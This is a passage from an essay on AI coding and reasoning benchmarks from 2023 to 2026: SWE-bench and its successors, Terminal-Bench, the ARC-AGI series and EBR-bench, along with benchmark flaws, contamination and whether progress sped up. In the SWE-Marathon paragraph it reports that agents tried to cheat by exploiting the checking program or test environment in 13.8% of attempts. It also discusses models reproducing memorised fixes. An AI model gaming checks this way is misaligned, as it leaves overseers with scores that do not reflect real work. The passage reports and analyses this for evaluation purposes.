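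To compare models fairly, the benchmark's creators wrote mini-SWE-agent, a harness of about 100 lines of Python that gives the model only a command line. SWE-bench's website records a score of 65% with it in July 2025. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* lists dozens of models, all run in this harness, so differences in their scores come from the models.

| Model's release | Model | SWE-bench Verified, same harness |
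|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Grok 4 | 57.8% |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 69.0% |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4% |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.2% |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 95.0% |
| By September 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 97.0% |

The odds of success rose about 14-fold in the eleven months from Grok 4 to Claude Fable 5, with the harness unchanged. The best harness had raised GPT-4's odds by as much.

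On this test, at least, the cost of a fixed score also kept falling, as the essay implied it would. GPT-5 scored 69% at 27 cents per task, while a small DeepSeek model from the summer of 2026 scored 88.8% at about one cent.

More elaborate harnesses no longer helped much. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 88.6% in the minimal harness and 85.8% in Anthropic's Claude Code. GPT-5.5 scored 82.6% in the minimal harness and 76.4% in OpenAI's Codex. The comparison is slightly unfair to Claude Code and Codex, which spent only a third to a half as much per task. A restrictive harness can still lower a model's score. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* reports that scores rose significantly in February 2026 after Epoch upgraded its harness, test environments and token limits.

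Developers seem to have moved much of the harness's work into training. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes how RL in environments like SWE-bench teaches a model to explore a project and plan its changes, habits that programmers were writing into harnesses in 2024. So the split between model and harness is less clean than it looks in the table, because some of what now counts as a better model is unhobbling that the harness used to provide.

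### Why OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified

By early 2026, progress on SWE-bench Verified appeared to have slowed, as the best reported score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), published on 23 February, examines whether the remaining failures were due to the models' limitations or to flaws in the test.

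OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each one, and they found serious flaws in 59.4%:

- In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the hidden tests insisted on one way of writing the fix. One test imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the bug report never mentioned, so a correct fix with a different name would fail.
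- In 18.8%, the tests checked for things that the report had not asked for. One report described a single bug, but the original fix had dealt with three and the tests covered all of them.
- The remaining 5.1% had other problems.

That makes about 82 flawed tasks, or 16% of the whole test. OpenAI had picked the tasks that o3 failed most often, so the rate among the other 362 is probably much lower. If no model could pass the 82, the highest possible score would be about 84%, and the best models were already within 3 points of that.

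The other problem was contamination. The fixes are public, so models may have trained on them. In 2023 Jimenez and colleagues found little sign of this, as most models did about equally well on bugs from before and after the start of that year. In 2026 OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash for up to 15 turns per task. For some tasks, each of the three could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of the problem. Gemini did so when given only the task's identification number. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In its reasoning on one of them, it mentioned that a later version of the software had added the option that the hidden tests required.

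OpenAI concluded that higher scores on the test no longer reflected real improvement and stopped reporting them. It published examples of memorised tasks but did not say how many there were, so outsiders cannot tell how many points contamination added to scores.

Six weeks later Anthropic reported 93.9% for Claude Mythos Preview, up from 80.8% for Claude Opus 4.6 in February. A commenter on *Claude Mythos System Card Preview* called this a huge, discontinuous jump and had not been sure that such a score was possible. OpenAI's audit implied that a score this high should not be possible. Claude Opus 5 later scored 97%, failing only 15 tasks, so it must have passed at least 67 of the 82 flawed ones.

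Memorization could explain this, since a model trained on the original fix can reproduce its function name. A strong model might also infer the maintainers' choices from the surrounding code, or the engineers may have labeled some solvable tasks impossible. Contamination alone doesn't easily explain the timing, because most of the fixes had been public for years and earlier models had also trained on public code.

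The low ceiling may also have hidden real progress. Willison has collected accounts from programmers who noticed a sharp improvement in coding agents in late 2025. AI researcher Andrej Karpathy wrote that they "basically didn't work before December and basically work since". The best score in the common harness rose only from 70% to about 76% that autumn, but if the ceiling was near 84%, that was almost half the possible gain.

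### SWE-Bench Pro

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, a harder test from Scale AI. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) notes that 161 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified need changes to only one or two lines. The newer test has 1,865 tasks from 41 projects in several programming languages, and the average fix changes 107 lines in about four files. People rewrote the task descriptions and listed the requirements that the hidden tests check.

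To limit contamination, Deng and colleagues used public projects whose licences make companies wary of training on them, and private code bought from start-ups. They published 731 of the tasks and held back 858. For the 276 based on the start-ups' code, they publish only the scores.

Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* gives the first top scores, from September 2025, as 23.3% for GPT-5 and 23.1% for Claude Opus 4.1. These figures were too low because Scale had capped the cost and number of steps of each attempt. It now lists GPT-5 on its high setting at 41.8%, with no cost cap and a limit of 250 steps instead of 50. Measuring progress from 23% therefore overstates how much the models improved, because part of the gain came from relaxing these limits.

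OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, published later in 2026, reports that the best score on the public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. It also reports that another audit again found broken tasks. An automated review supervised by researchers found 200, or 27.4% of the public set, and a separate review by software engineers found 249, or 34.1%. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation.

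Some of these flaws raise scores, because weak tests accept incomplete fixes. The engineers named this as the main problem in 9.4% of the tasks, and the automated review did so in 4.1%. Most of the other flaws should make correct fixes fail, and by either count they affect roughly a quarter of the tasks. The highest possible score without memorizing fixes or guessing unstated requirements would then be about 75 to 77%, which the best model had already passed. Memorization is a less likely explanation here than on SWE-bench Verified, because OpenAI found fewer and milder cases of contamination, and no model could recite a whole fix. It is more likely that the model guessed unstated requirements correctly or that the auditors were too strict.

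### Terminal-Bench and longer tasks

Terminal-Bench covers a wider range of work. It gives an agent a command line and a job, such as compiling an old program or configuring a server, and a script checks the result. In November 2025 the best reported score on version 2.0 was 58.1%, by OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. By June 2026 Claude Mythos 5 had reached 88.0% on version 2.1, according to a table by R&D World (2026).

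The test's makers have since released a harder edition, version 4.0, on which OpenAI reported 57.9% for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Claude Fable 5 scored 84.3% on version 2.1 and 44.5% on version 4.0. The 40-point difference comes from the questions, so a graph that combined scores from successive versions would show a false drop in performance.

FrontierCode, from Cognition, requires code that works and meets the standards of a well-kept professional project. On its main set, Astra scored 53.3% in September, even with an extra instruction from OpenAI to write clean code that a project could accept. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had released three months earlier, scored 53.5%. Ordinary SWE-bench scores don't measure these standards. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), project maintainers judged whether they would accept patches that had passed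 the tests.

*SWE-Marathon* (2026) tests agents on 20 long tasks that take an average of 27 million tokens per attempt. The leading agents of June 2026 solved fewer than 30% of them. In 13.8% of attempts, the agent tried to cheat by exploiting the checking program or the test environment. Training on automatic checks could easily produce this behaviour, because it rewards whatever passes the check.

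### The 2025 ICPC

Programming contests, unlike these long projects, consist of short, self-contained problems. At the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), the leading contest for university students, teams of three have five hours to solve about a dozen problems, and a program checks each submission against hidden test data. The Decoder reported in *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest* (2025) that OpenAI's system solved all 12 problems that year, while the best human team solved 11.

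A margin of one problem in one contest is weak evidence of who is the better programmer. The contrast with repair work is more informative, because at about the same time GPT-5 was failing more than half of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, even under the generous limits, although professional engineers routinely do work of that kind. Contest problems are precisely stated and quick to check, so a lab can train on huge numbers of them, whereas training on changes to large, unfamiliar projects is slower and more expensive.

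### Steady gains or a payoff from RL

| Test | Release | Early top score | Latest top score | Time from release to saturation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench (original) | October 2023 | 2% | 20% (August 2024) | Replaced after 10 months, far from saturated |
| SWE-bench Verified | August 2024 | 33% | 97% (September 2026) | 18 months by OpenAI's audit, about 24 by the date of Vals AI's final list |
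| SWE-Bench Pro, public tasks | September 2025 | 23%, or 42% without the caps | 80% | About 8 months |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 and 2.1 | November 2025 | 58% | 88% (June 2026) | Close to saturated after 7 months |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 2026 | | 58% (September 2026) | Not saturated |
| SWE-Marathon | June 2026 | Under 30% | | Not saturated |

Later tests have saturated faster, but this is weak evidence that progress is speeding up. Models were already much stronger when those tests appeared, so scores started higher and had less room to rise. The two SWE-bench successors also saturated early because a large share of their tasks were broken.

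The scores in the common harness are a better guide to pace. In the six months between GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6, the odds of success rose 1.6-fold. If the odds double with each OOM, that rise takes about 0.7 OOMs, close to the 0.5 that Aschenbrenner's rates for hardware and algorithms imply for six months. In the next four months, up to Claude Fable 5, the odds rose more than fivefold. That would take about 2.4 OOMs, while his rates imply only a third of an OOM. The flawed tasks probably reduced the measured gain in the first period, so actual progress may have been steadier. But the total for the ten months is about 3 OOMs, nearly four times what his rates imply.

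RL on tasks that a computer can check more naturally explains a gain of that size. The procedure used to build SWE-bench can turn almost any well-tested project into training tasks, each with a built-in reward. Jimenez and colleagues published 19,000 similar examples with the original benchmark, though they did not require tests for each one. Deng and colleagues note that other researchers have used tasks of this kind for RL. The early harness gains, the later absorption of those skills into the models and the ICPC result all fit this account. So do the scores on FrontierCode, where the top score did not change over the summer while the top score on Terminal-Bench 4.0 rose by 13 points, although three months is a short period for comparison.

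The case is inconclusive for two reasons. First, if models had learned only to do well on familiar public projects, they should have done very badly on the start-ups' private code in SWE-Bench Pro. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 17.8% there, only about 5 points below its 22.7% on public code. Second, the largest jump came with Claude Mythos Preview, a new model whose training compute is not public, so a bigger pretraining run could account for some of it.

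Scores on SWE-bench passed Devin's 14% within months. This supports Aschenbrenner's forecast that chatbots would turn into agents, although the gains came largely from what he calls unhobbling, meaning changes that let a model use abilities it already has.

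## Abstract puzzles and unfamiliar games, 2019 to 2026

High scores in mathematics and programming do not show whether models have become more capable in general, because labs can train on millions of similar problems whose answers a program can check. In 2019 François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, published a test designed to make this kind of preparation useless.

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, François Chollet argues that skill at a task is a poor sign of intelligence, because developers can produce such skill with enough training data. A program can beat the world champion at Go and be unable to play anything else. He defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills. By this definition, a good test uses tasks that are new to the system, gives only a few examples of each, and requires little prior knowledge.

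### A sample puzzle

ARC-AGI-1, the test François Chollet built, consists of puzzles on grids of up to 30 by 30 cells in ten colours. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of input and output grids that all follow one hidden rule. The solver has to infer the rule and draw the correct output for a new input. The rules rely only on ideas that small children have, such as objects, counting, symmetry, and inside and outside.

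In an invented puzzle in the same format, the first example's input has three separate shapes on a black background, the largest of them red and at the top, and the output is a row of three red cells. The rule might be "always draw three cells in the colour of the top shape". The second example rules that out, because its input has a small green shape above a larger blue one and its output is two blue cells. A rule that fits both examples is to draw one cell for each shape, all in the colour of the largest. If the new input has four shapes and the largest is yellow, the answer is a row of four yellow cells.

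Each of these steps is easy, and people solve an average ARC-AGI-1 puzzle in about 30 seconds. But every puzzle has its own rule, so remembering other puzzles helps little, and two or three examples are far too few for ordinary statistical learning.

### From 2019 to o3

Sceptics of scaling had good reason to expect ARC-AGI-1 to remain hard for larger models. If those models only stored and recombined more of their training text, they would keep failing at puzzles whose rules appear nowhere in that text. Models did keep failing for five years. By Chollet's account, GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o scored about 5% in 2024. Growth of roughly 3 OOMs from GPT-3 to GPT-4 nearly saturated MMLU, a test of knowledge, but raised ARC-AGI-1 scores by only about 5 points.

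Programs written specially for the puzzles did better. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes the contests. The 2020 winner solved about 20% of the private puzzles by trying combinations of hand-written operations until one reproduced the examples, and entrants relied mostly on this method for three more years. In 2024 Chollet and Mike Knoop launched the ARC Prize, with more than $1 million in prizes. That year test-time training, in which a model briefly trains on each puzzle's own examples before answering, reached 53.5% on the private puzzles.

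In December 2024, OpenAI's o3, the successor to its first reasoning model, scored 75.7% on a private set of puzzles that each take a person half a minute. It scored 87.5% when OpenAI let it use about 172 times as much compute. Chollet's announcement put the cost of the lower-compute setting at about $20 a puzzle. At the same rate, the higher-compute setting would cost about $3,400 a puzzle, though ARC Prize later suggested that the true figure might be nearer $30,000.

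Using 172 times as much compute, or 2.2 OOMs more, raised the odds of a right answer only 2.2-fold. The gain over GPT-4o was much larger, with the odds rising almost sixtyfold in seven months. If the odds doubled with each OOM, that gain would take about 6 OOMs, but Aschenbrenner's rates for hardware and algorithms give about 0.6 for those seven months.

The version of o3 that ARC Prize tested had also trained on three-quarters of the public practice puzzles. This was within the rules, because Chollet had published them for that purpose, but it meant that the kind of task wasn't entirely new to the model. Still, OpenAI could hardly have got from 5% to 76% with a few hundred practice puzzles if the model had been unable to work out new rules at all. *ARC-AGI-3* accepts that reasoning models have some of the ability the test was designed to measure. It also reports that the latest base models,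 which don't reason at test time, still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 in March 2026. This counts against the claim that each OOM of effective compute brings a similar gain, because scores on this test didn't improve much without unhobbling.

### ARC-AGI-2

ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025. It has the same format as the first version, but solvers must apply several rules in sequence, and people take about five minutes on each puzzle. The foundation tested the puzzles on more than 400 untrained people to make sure that every puzzle was solvable.

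| Date | System | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Best contest entry | 24% |
| December 2025 | Poetiq | 54% |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 69 to 75% |
| December 2026 | Best contest entry | 91% |

Poetiq, a start-up, wrapped commercial models in software that proposes an answer, checks it against the examples and revises it. The figures for Poetiq and Claude are from IntuitionLabs, a software company. Google also reported 84.6% in February 2026 for a version of Gemini 3 that reasons at length, so the test was nearly saturated eleven months after its release.

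Contest entries run offline on modest hardware, which makes their progress harder to credit to large training runs. The winning 2025 entry used a model with only 4 billion parameters and, according to ARC Prize, cost $0.20 a puzzle. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that four teams passed 85% the following year. Yi-Chia Chen won with 91.25%. A model with 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, reached about 36% on the contest's public leaderboard, whereas GPT-3, with more than two thousand times as many parameters, scored zero on the easier test.

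These small systems did well because their makers prepared them for this one kind of puzzle. *ARC-AGI-3* describes how a lab could prepare a large model the same way. The lab would ask the model to invent puzzles, solve them and check the solutions, then train it on the reasoning that led to correct solutions, and repeat this millions of times. Private puzzles would then be familiar to the model even if nobody had leaked them. The foundation believes this has happened with the leading models, on purpose or by accident.

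There is little published evidence that AI labs trained models on invented puzzles in bulk. ARC puzzles reach a model as tables of digits that stand for colours. When ARC Prize tested Gemini 3 Deep Think, the prompt didn't mention ARC or any colours, but the model's reasoning called 3 green and 6 magenta, as ARC's own colour code does. This is convincing evidence that the model had seen ARC material, but it doesn't show that Google trained it on invented puzzles in bulk. The puzzles have been on the web since 2019, so any model trained on web text could have picked up the colour code. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) makes the broader argument that models reason well only on subjects their training has covered.

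### Games without instructions

The foundation released ARC-AGI-3 on 25 March 2026 to address this problem, replacing puzzles with 135 small video games. A player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours and can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains the rules, what the keys do or how to win. A model gets only a short prompt stating that it is playing a game and should try to win.

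Each game is a series of levels. The first level is easy enough that random moves sometimes win it, and the later ones combine everything the player has learned so far. The designers avoided numbers, letters and familiar symbols, and they rejected a level if random play solved it more than once in 10,000 tries. They published 25 of the easier games as a demonstration and kept 110 others private. The private games have different mechanics, so that practising on the public ones would help less. ARC Prize uses 55 of the private games to test commercial models.

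The score measures how few actions a player needs. For each level the foundation takes the median number of actions among the people who completed it, called the human baseline, and computes

level score = (human baseline / AI's actions)²

with a cap slightly above the human level. If people need 10 actions and the model needs 20, it scores 25%, and if it needs 100 it scores 1%. Later levels count for more. In a five-level game, the weights run from 1/15 for the first level to 5/15 for the last. A model that clears the first three levels in twice the human number of actions scores 10% for the game, and one that clears them as efficiently as people do scores 40%.

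ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) gives the human score as 100%, meaning that some people can solve each game, though a typical person would not solve them all. Ten people tried each game, and the designers kept it if at least two finished. The human baseline for the hardest levels comes from the few who got that far.

| Date | Model | ARC Prize's standard harness | Harness with the provider's own memory features |
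|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| December 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | |

A score of 0.5% is equivalent to clearing only the introductory level, at human speed, in about four of the 55 games. Claude Opus 4.6 got this score weeks after scoring about 70% on ARC-AGI-2. The next models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, did no better, and both scored below 1%. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* covers an ARC Prize analysis of 160 games they played.

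GPT-6 Astra's results six months after the launch surprised the test's designers, who had expected that even a model that solved the games would need much more trial and error than people. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra, in the harness with memory features, beat the human baseline on 96% of levels and used about half as many actions on average. ARC Prize found that leading models tend either to fail a game outright or to play it about as efficiently as a person once they have worked out its mechanics. Astra kept notes in its own shorthand of coordinates and rules, recording, for instance, the turn, its position and what it was carrying.

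The two best runs cost about $26,000 and $19,000, or roughly $470 and $340 a game. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 for each game they tried, plus $5 for each one they finished.

### What the harness contributed

One model's scores on the same private games differ by 37 points. The explanation depends on what the harness did, so *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) oversimplifies by crediting the harness with the higher score.

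OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had raised the issue in July, after GPT-5.6 Sol's poor result. The standard harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. Sol could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plan behind them, so it had to work out the game again at every turn. Once the record of a game passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part. OpenAI's version kept the reasoning and had the model summarise the record when it grew too long (compaction). According to IT之家's *OpenAI两项改进让GPT-5.6 Sol在AI基准ARC-AGI-3上提分188%* (2026), Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote a sixth as many tokens. Both scores are from the easier public games, so the starting score is higher than 7.8%.

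ARC Prize tested Astra in a harness that works in the same way. It contains no hints about the games and no special tools, so Astra had to learn each game by playing it. This harness matches the human testers' conditions more closely than the standard one, because people also remember what they were thinking a move ago. The standard harness tests how well a model copes when it has to decide for itself what to write down. ARC Prize thinks a truly general system should manage that too, and now publishes both scores.

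With the memory features, Astra scored between 96.7% and 99.9% at every reasoning setting, including with reasoning switched off. In the standard harness, it scored 62.7% at maximum effort, 17.5% at low effort, and 35.2% with reasoning off. One possible explanation for it scoring higher with reasoning off than at low effort is that it then does its thinking in the visible reply, which the standard harness carries forward, whereas at low effort it thinks in private and loses the result. If so, much of the 37-point gap between the two setups comes from Astra losing its earlier reasoning in the standard harness.

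A better memory wouldn't necessarily let every model do as well. Sol had the same two improvements in July and reached 38% on the easier games, while Astra came close to 100% on the harder ones two months later, so the difference comes from the model.

Some results come from harnesses built specifically for these games. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, by Zeng, Wang and colleagues, describes one that makes a model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happens, and use it to plan. The team ran a weaker model first, then ran a stronger one on the games where the weaker model did badly, and kept the better score for each game, which inflates the total. NVIDIA (2026) says its agent system raised Claude Opus 5's score from 30% to 100%, but the two scores come from different conditions. ARC Prize gives no weight to results on the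 public games, and to show why, it released a program that scores 100% on them by replaying human moves.

ARC Prize's own evidence against engineered harnesses is mixed. Researchers at Duke University built a harness while looking at three public games, and ARC Prize then tried it on the rest. Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 0% to 97% on one of the remaining games and stayed at 0% on another. ARC Prize concludes that engineered harnesses don't carry over to unseen games, but this one did carry over to the game where the score reached 97%.

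Simple harnesses also seem to hold up better as models improve. Tufa Labs, which won ARC Prize's mid-2026 contest for small open models, told ARC Prize that hand-made tools had hurt its entry and that the gains came from better base models and from letting the model see images. As with SWE-bench, models appear to be taking over work that programmers once did in the harness.

### A board game that takes practice

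Astra needed to learn each ARC game only once, in a single sitting. Epoch AI designed EBR-bench to test slower learning by having a model play the board game *Earthborne Rangers* repeatedly. The player builds a deck of cards, explores a wilderness, and finds and completes up to 21 objectives. Epoch AI chose the game because few people write about it online and it needs almost no spatial reasoning. A person takes two to four hours to play through the part used in the benchmark.

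The first results, in Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026), were poor. Models played up to 30 times, took notes, and knew that only the last fifth of their games would count, but their scores stayed flat and far below the 20 objectives that an experienced player had reached. They stuck to a few types of deck instead of using the practice games to try many. They took 2.1 points of fatigue, the game's form of damage, per round, compared with 3.5 for random play and 0.6 for the expert. A strategy guide written by an experienced player added only 2 to 3.5 objectives. Epoch AI concluded that models were still fairly limited by what their training had covered, and that more test-time compute would not fix every weakness.

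The result depended partly on the set-up. Changing only the point at which its record was compacted shifted GPT-5.5's score by 13 percentage points. Outside auditors in July praised the game as a test but thought the arrangements for notes and memory held the models back.

In September, GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score in more than half of its attempts by exploiting one overpowered card, according to Epoch AI's page of reports by its researcher Benjamin Ou. Earlier models had used the card but had not exploited it. The best human player had found the same trick, so it was hardly cheating, but it let a player skip most of the tactics that the test was meant to measure. Epoch AI banned the card and checked that several other leading models scored about the same without it.

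Models have improved even without the card. As of early December 2026, Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* reports that frontier models on average outperform the median person, and that occasional runs are as good as the best human's. The human results come from 13 people the researchers recruited through their own contacts.

More of the improvement now comes from practice. Epoch AI measures learning by comparing a model's score after ten playthroughs with its score after two. In July the difference was zero or negative. By October Claude Opus 5.5 gained 5 objectives in one setting, and other leading models gained 2 to 3. These are modest gains for eight extra games of several hours each. Models also improved over the same months at a far more popular card game. *AI systems are improving rapidly at Slay the Spire and its sequel* (Chen 2026) reports that they went from barely winning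 to winning over 90% of games at the easiest setting, and up to 20% at the hardest.

### Smooth gains, thresholds or training for the test

Scores on the ARC benchmarks have risen unevenly. ARC-AGI-1 scores barely moved for five years and then rose sharply within months. ARC-AGI-3 scores rose from 8% to 63% between July and September 2026, with both measured in the same harness.

A defender of compute counting can reply that a test score may rise suddenly while the abilities behind it grow evenly. According to ARC Prize, a player of ARC-AGI-3 has to explore, work out the rules, identify the goal and plan. Suppose a model must get all four right and has the same chance of success at each. The scores of 0.5% in March, 8% in July and 63% in September would then correspond to chances of 27%, 53% and 89%, a much more gradual rise. Squaring the efficiency score has a similar effect, since it keeps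 results near zero until a model plays almost as efficiently as people do.

This explains the shape of the curve better than its speed. In the calculation, the underlying chance still rises by 26 points in under four months and then by 36 points in two months. Aschenbrenner's rates for hardware and algorithms would have added about a sixth of an OOM in those two months. Astra may have been a much larger model than Sol, and labs' training runs grow in jumps, but in that case the yearly average would be a poor guide to any particular test.

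Thresholds fit the details better. Models began to do well on ARC-AGI-1 when they began to reason before answering, and base models without that ability still struggle with it. ARC Prize found that models tend either to fail an ARC-AGI-3 game or to play it well, which also looks like a threshold. Keeping Astra's reasoning between moves was enough for it to pass that threshold on nearly every game. But nobody knows where a threshold is until a model has passed it, so this theory can't provide the advance forecasts that compute counting promised.

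Training for the test explains much of what happened on ARC-AGI-2. A tiny model with no general pretraining scored 36%, which it couldn't have done by being intelligent in Chollet's sense. The puzzles had a fixed format, so anyone could write similar ones to train on. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* describes the whole series as a test of abstraction that became a target for optimisation. The best evidence for this view is that Claude Opus 4.6 scored about 70% on the familiar format and 0.5% on the new one.

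The case that a lab trained for the test is weaker for ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI had reasons to target the benchmark, since it had complained publicly about its July score and then advertised the 99.9% when it launched Astra. The public games had also been available for months as templates for synthetic ones. But the private games use different mechanics, and the same model's scores also jumped on *Earthborne Rangers*, which has no surface resemblance to the ARC games. A lab that trained only on imitation ARC games would not have expected the *Earthborne Rangers* jump. Training on many kinds of games and long tasks could produce both jumps, but training that broad is hard to distinguish from making a model more generally capable.

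The sceptics were therefore wrong about the prediction that mattered most to them, that models would keep failing at unfamiliar tasks, but they were right that scaling up pretraining alone would not be enough. ARC Prize calls Astra meaningful progress towards generalisation but not AGI, because the benchmark's games are small and predictable and have fixed goals.

Faisal reports that the foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require inventing new ideas. The first scores will be the most informative, because models trained before the release can't have practised on the format. Opus 4.6's first score on ARC-AGI-3 was 0.5%. If the leading models of early 2027 start far above that on ARC-AGI-4, and people find the two tests equally easy, training for the test will be a much less plausible explanation for the improvement.

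## The overall pace of progress and whether it sped up

GPQA separated the models of 2023 and 2024 but no longer separates those of 2026, and ARC-AGI-3 is too hard for models from before this year to be ranked by it. A forecast that runs from GPT-4 to 2027 needs a single scale for the whole period. The best known is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), in which Epoch AI combines scores from a few dozen benchmarks. By that index, the best models have improved more than twice as fast since reasoning models arrived as before.

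### How the index joins many tests

ECI uses item response theory, a method from exam design that lets examiners compare pupils who sat different papers. The theory gives each model one number for its ability, C. It gives each benchmark a difficulty, D, and a slope, a. The expected score is

score = σ(a × (C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

The function σ is the S-curve that forecasters fit to individual benchmarks. A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Each extra point of ability multiplies the odds of a right answer by eᵃ, so a larger slope a makes scores rise more sharply around that point. The table applies the formula to two imaginary benchmarks.

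| Model's ability | Easier test (D = 130, a = 0.1) | Harder test (D = 150, a = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| 130 | 50% | 2% |
| 140 | 73% | 12% |
| 150 | 88% | 50% |
| 160 | 95% | 88% |

Suppose one model has taken only the easier test and scored 73%, and another has taken only the harder one and scored 88%. Their abilities are 140 and 160, although they have never answered the same question. In practice nobody knows the difficulties and slopes beforehand, so a program looks for the abilities, difficulties and slopes that together best reproduce all the known scores. This works only because many models have taken overlapping sets of tests. The overlap is thin, because a typical model has scores on a minority of the benchmarks.

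The scale's units depend on two choices. The first is to set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, which matters no more than the choice between Celsius and Fahrenheit. The second is to assume that every benchmark follows the same S-curve, which affects whether progress looks steady or accelerating. Suppose someone replaced every ability C with 2 raised to the power C/10 and redrew the curve to match. The new numbers would predict exactly the same test scores, so no test score can show which set is right. But the step from 150 to 160 on the original scale would become four times as large as the step from 130 to 140, and steady progress would become accelerating progress.

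ECI can therefore rank models fairly well, but any claim about how fast ability grows depends partly on the assumed curve. Smoothly stretching the scale can turn a straight trend into a curved one, but it can't create a sudden change in slope. It also has much less effect on a comparison between two companies whose models cover the same part of the scale.

### The record since GPT-4

| Release | Model | ECI | 90% range |
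|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 126.2 | 121 to 130 |
| May 2024 | GPT-4o | 128.8 | 124 to 131 |
| December 2024 | o1 | 142.7 | 141 to 144 |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 150 | fixed |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 155.1 | 153 to 157 |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 159 to 166 |

Epoch AI fitted one straight line to the ten record-setting models without long reasoning, with a slope of 6 points a year, and another to the thirteen record-setting reasoning models, with a slope of 14. Fable 5 still held the record on 1 September 2026, when it was about 2.5 points below the reasoning line. Its record had then stood for twelve weeks, longer than any since o1's, which lasted fifteen. Extended to early December, the reasoning line gives about 169 for the next record-setting model, with a 90% range of 165 to 175. The data predate GPT-6 Astra and its successors.

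The pace changed over the period covered by the 6-point slope. The record rose only 3.8 points in the fifteen months from GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, or 3 points a year, then 7.6 points in the eight months to GPT-4.5, or about 11 a year. None of these models reasoned at length, so something had sped up before o1 appeared. In an earlier analysis of data to December 2025, Epoch AI dated the acceleration to April 2024, five months before OpenAI released its first reasoning models, and found that the best score had grown almost twice as fast over the latest two years as over the two before.

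The data for that analysis also include GLaM, a Google model from December 2021, which scored 109. GPT-4 scored 126 fifteen months later, a gain of about 13 points a year. GLaM's range runs from 89 to 116, so this pace is very uncertain, but it is close to that of the reasoning models. Over this longer period, progress was fast until GPT-4, slow for a little over a year, and then fast again. Compute counting can explain the slow period, because no developer had released a model much larger than GPT-4 by January 2025. Because the slow period followed a faster one, using it as the baseline makes the later speedup look larger.

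Small differences on the index mean little. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 scores 4 points lower than the March version. Gemini 3 Pro led GPT-5.2 by 2 points in the December 2025 edition, but GPT-5.2 was slightly ahead by September 2026, although neither model had changed.

### Eight curves on four measures

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), published in April, tests the speed-up more formally. It covers four measures:

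- ECI itself.
- The logarithm of METR's task-length measure, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time.
- An index that applies item response theory to MATH, FrontierMath and other mathematics tests.
- A similar index for WeirdML, a test in which models write programs that learn to classify unusual data.

The researchers fitted eight curves to each measure. The slowest was a single straight line, another was a pair of separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models, and the rest bent upwards. The fastest was a hyperbola, which reaches infinity on a definite date. A curve with more adjustable parts fits old data better, so the researchers judged each curve by its forecasts. They fitted the curves to the scores up to a certain date, measured the error in each curve's forecasts for the next six months, then moved the date forward by one model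 and repeated the test. They also dropped individual data points to see whether the ranking changed.

The pair of lines did best on three of the four measures. Reasoning models showed a one-off jump and then a trend two to three times as steep. Several upward-bending curves did nearly as well on each measure taken alone, so the data support a speed-up but don't determine its shape. A steeper straight line and a hyperbola lead to very different forecasts for the years ahead.

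On WeirdML, a single straight line fit the scores best. The benchmark gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that labs have not used RL to train models for such conditions. It adds that WeirdML has only about a year of scores from before reasoning models, which makes a break in the trend hard to detect. The three measures that did speed up draw heavily on programming and mathematics, where labs have trained hardest, so the speed-up may be smaller in other areas.

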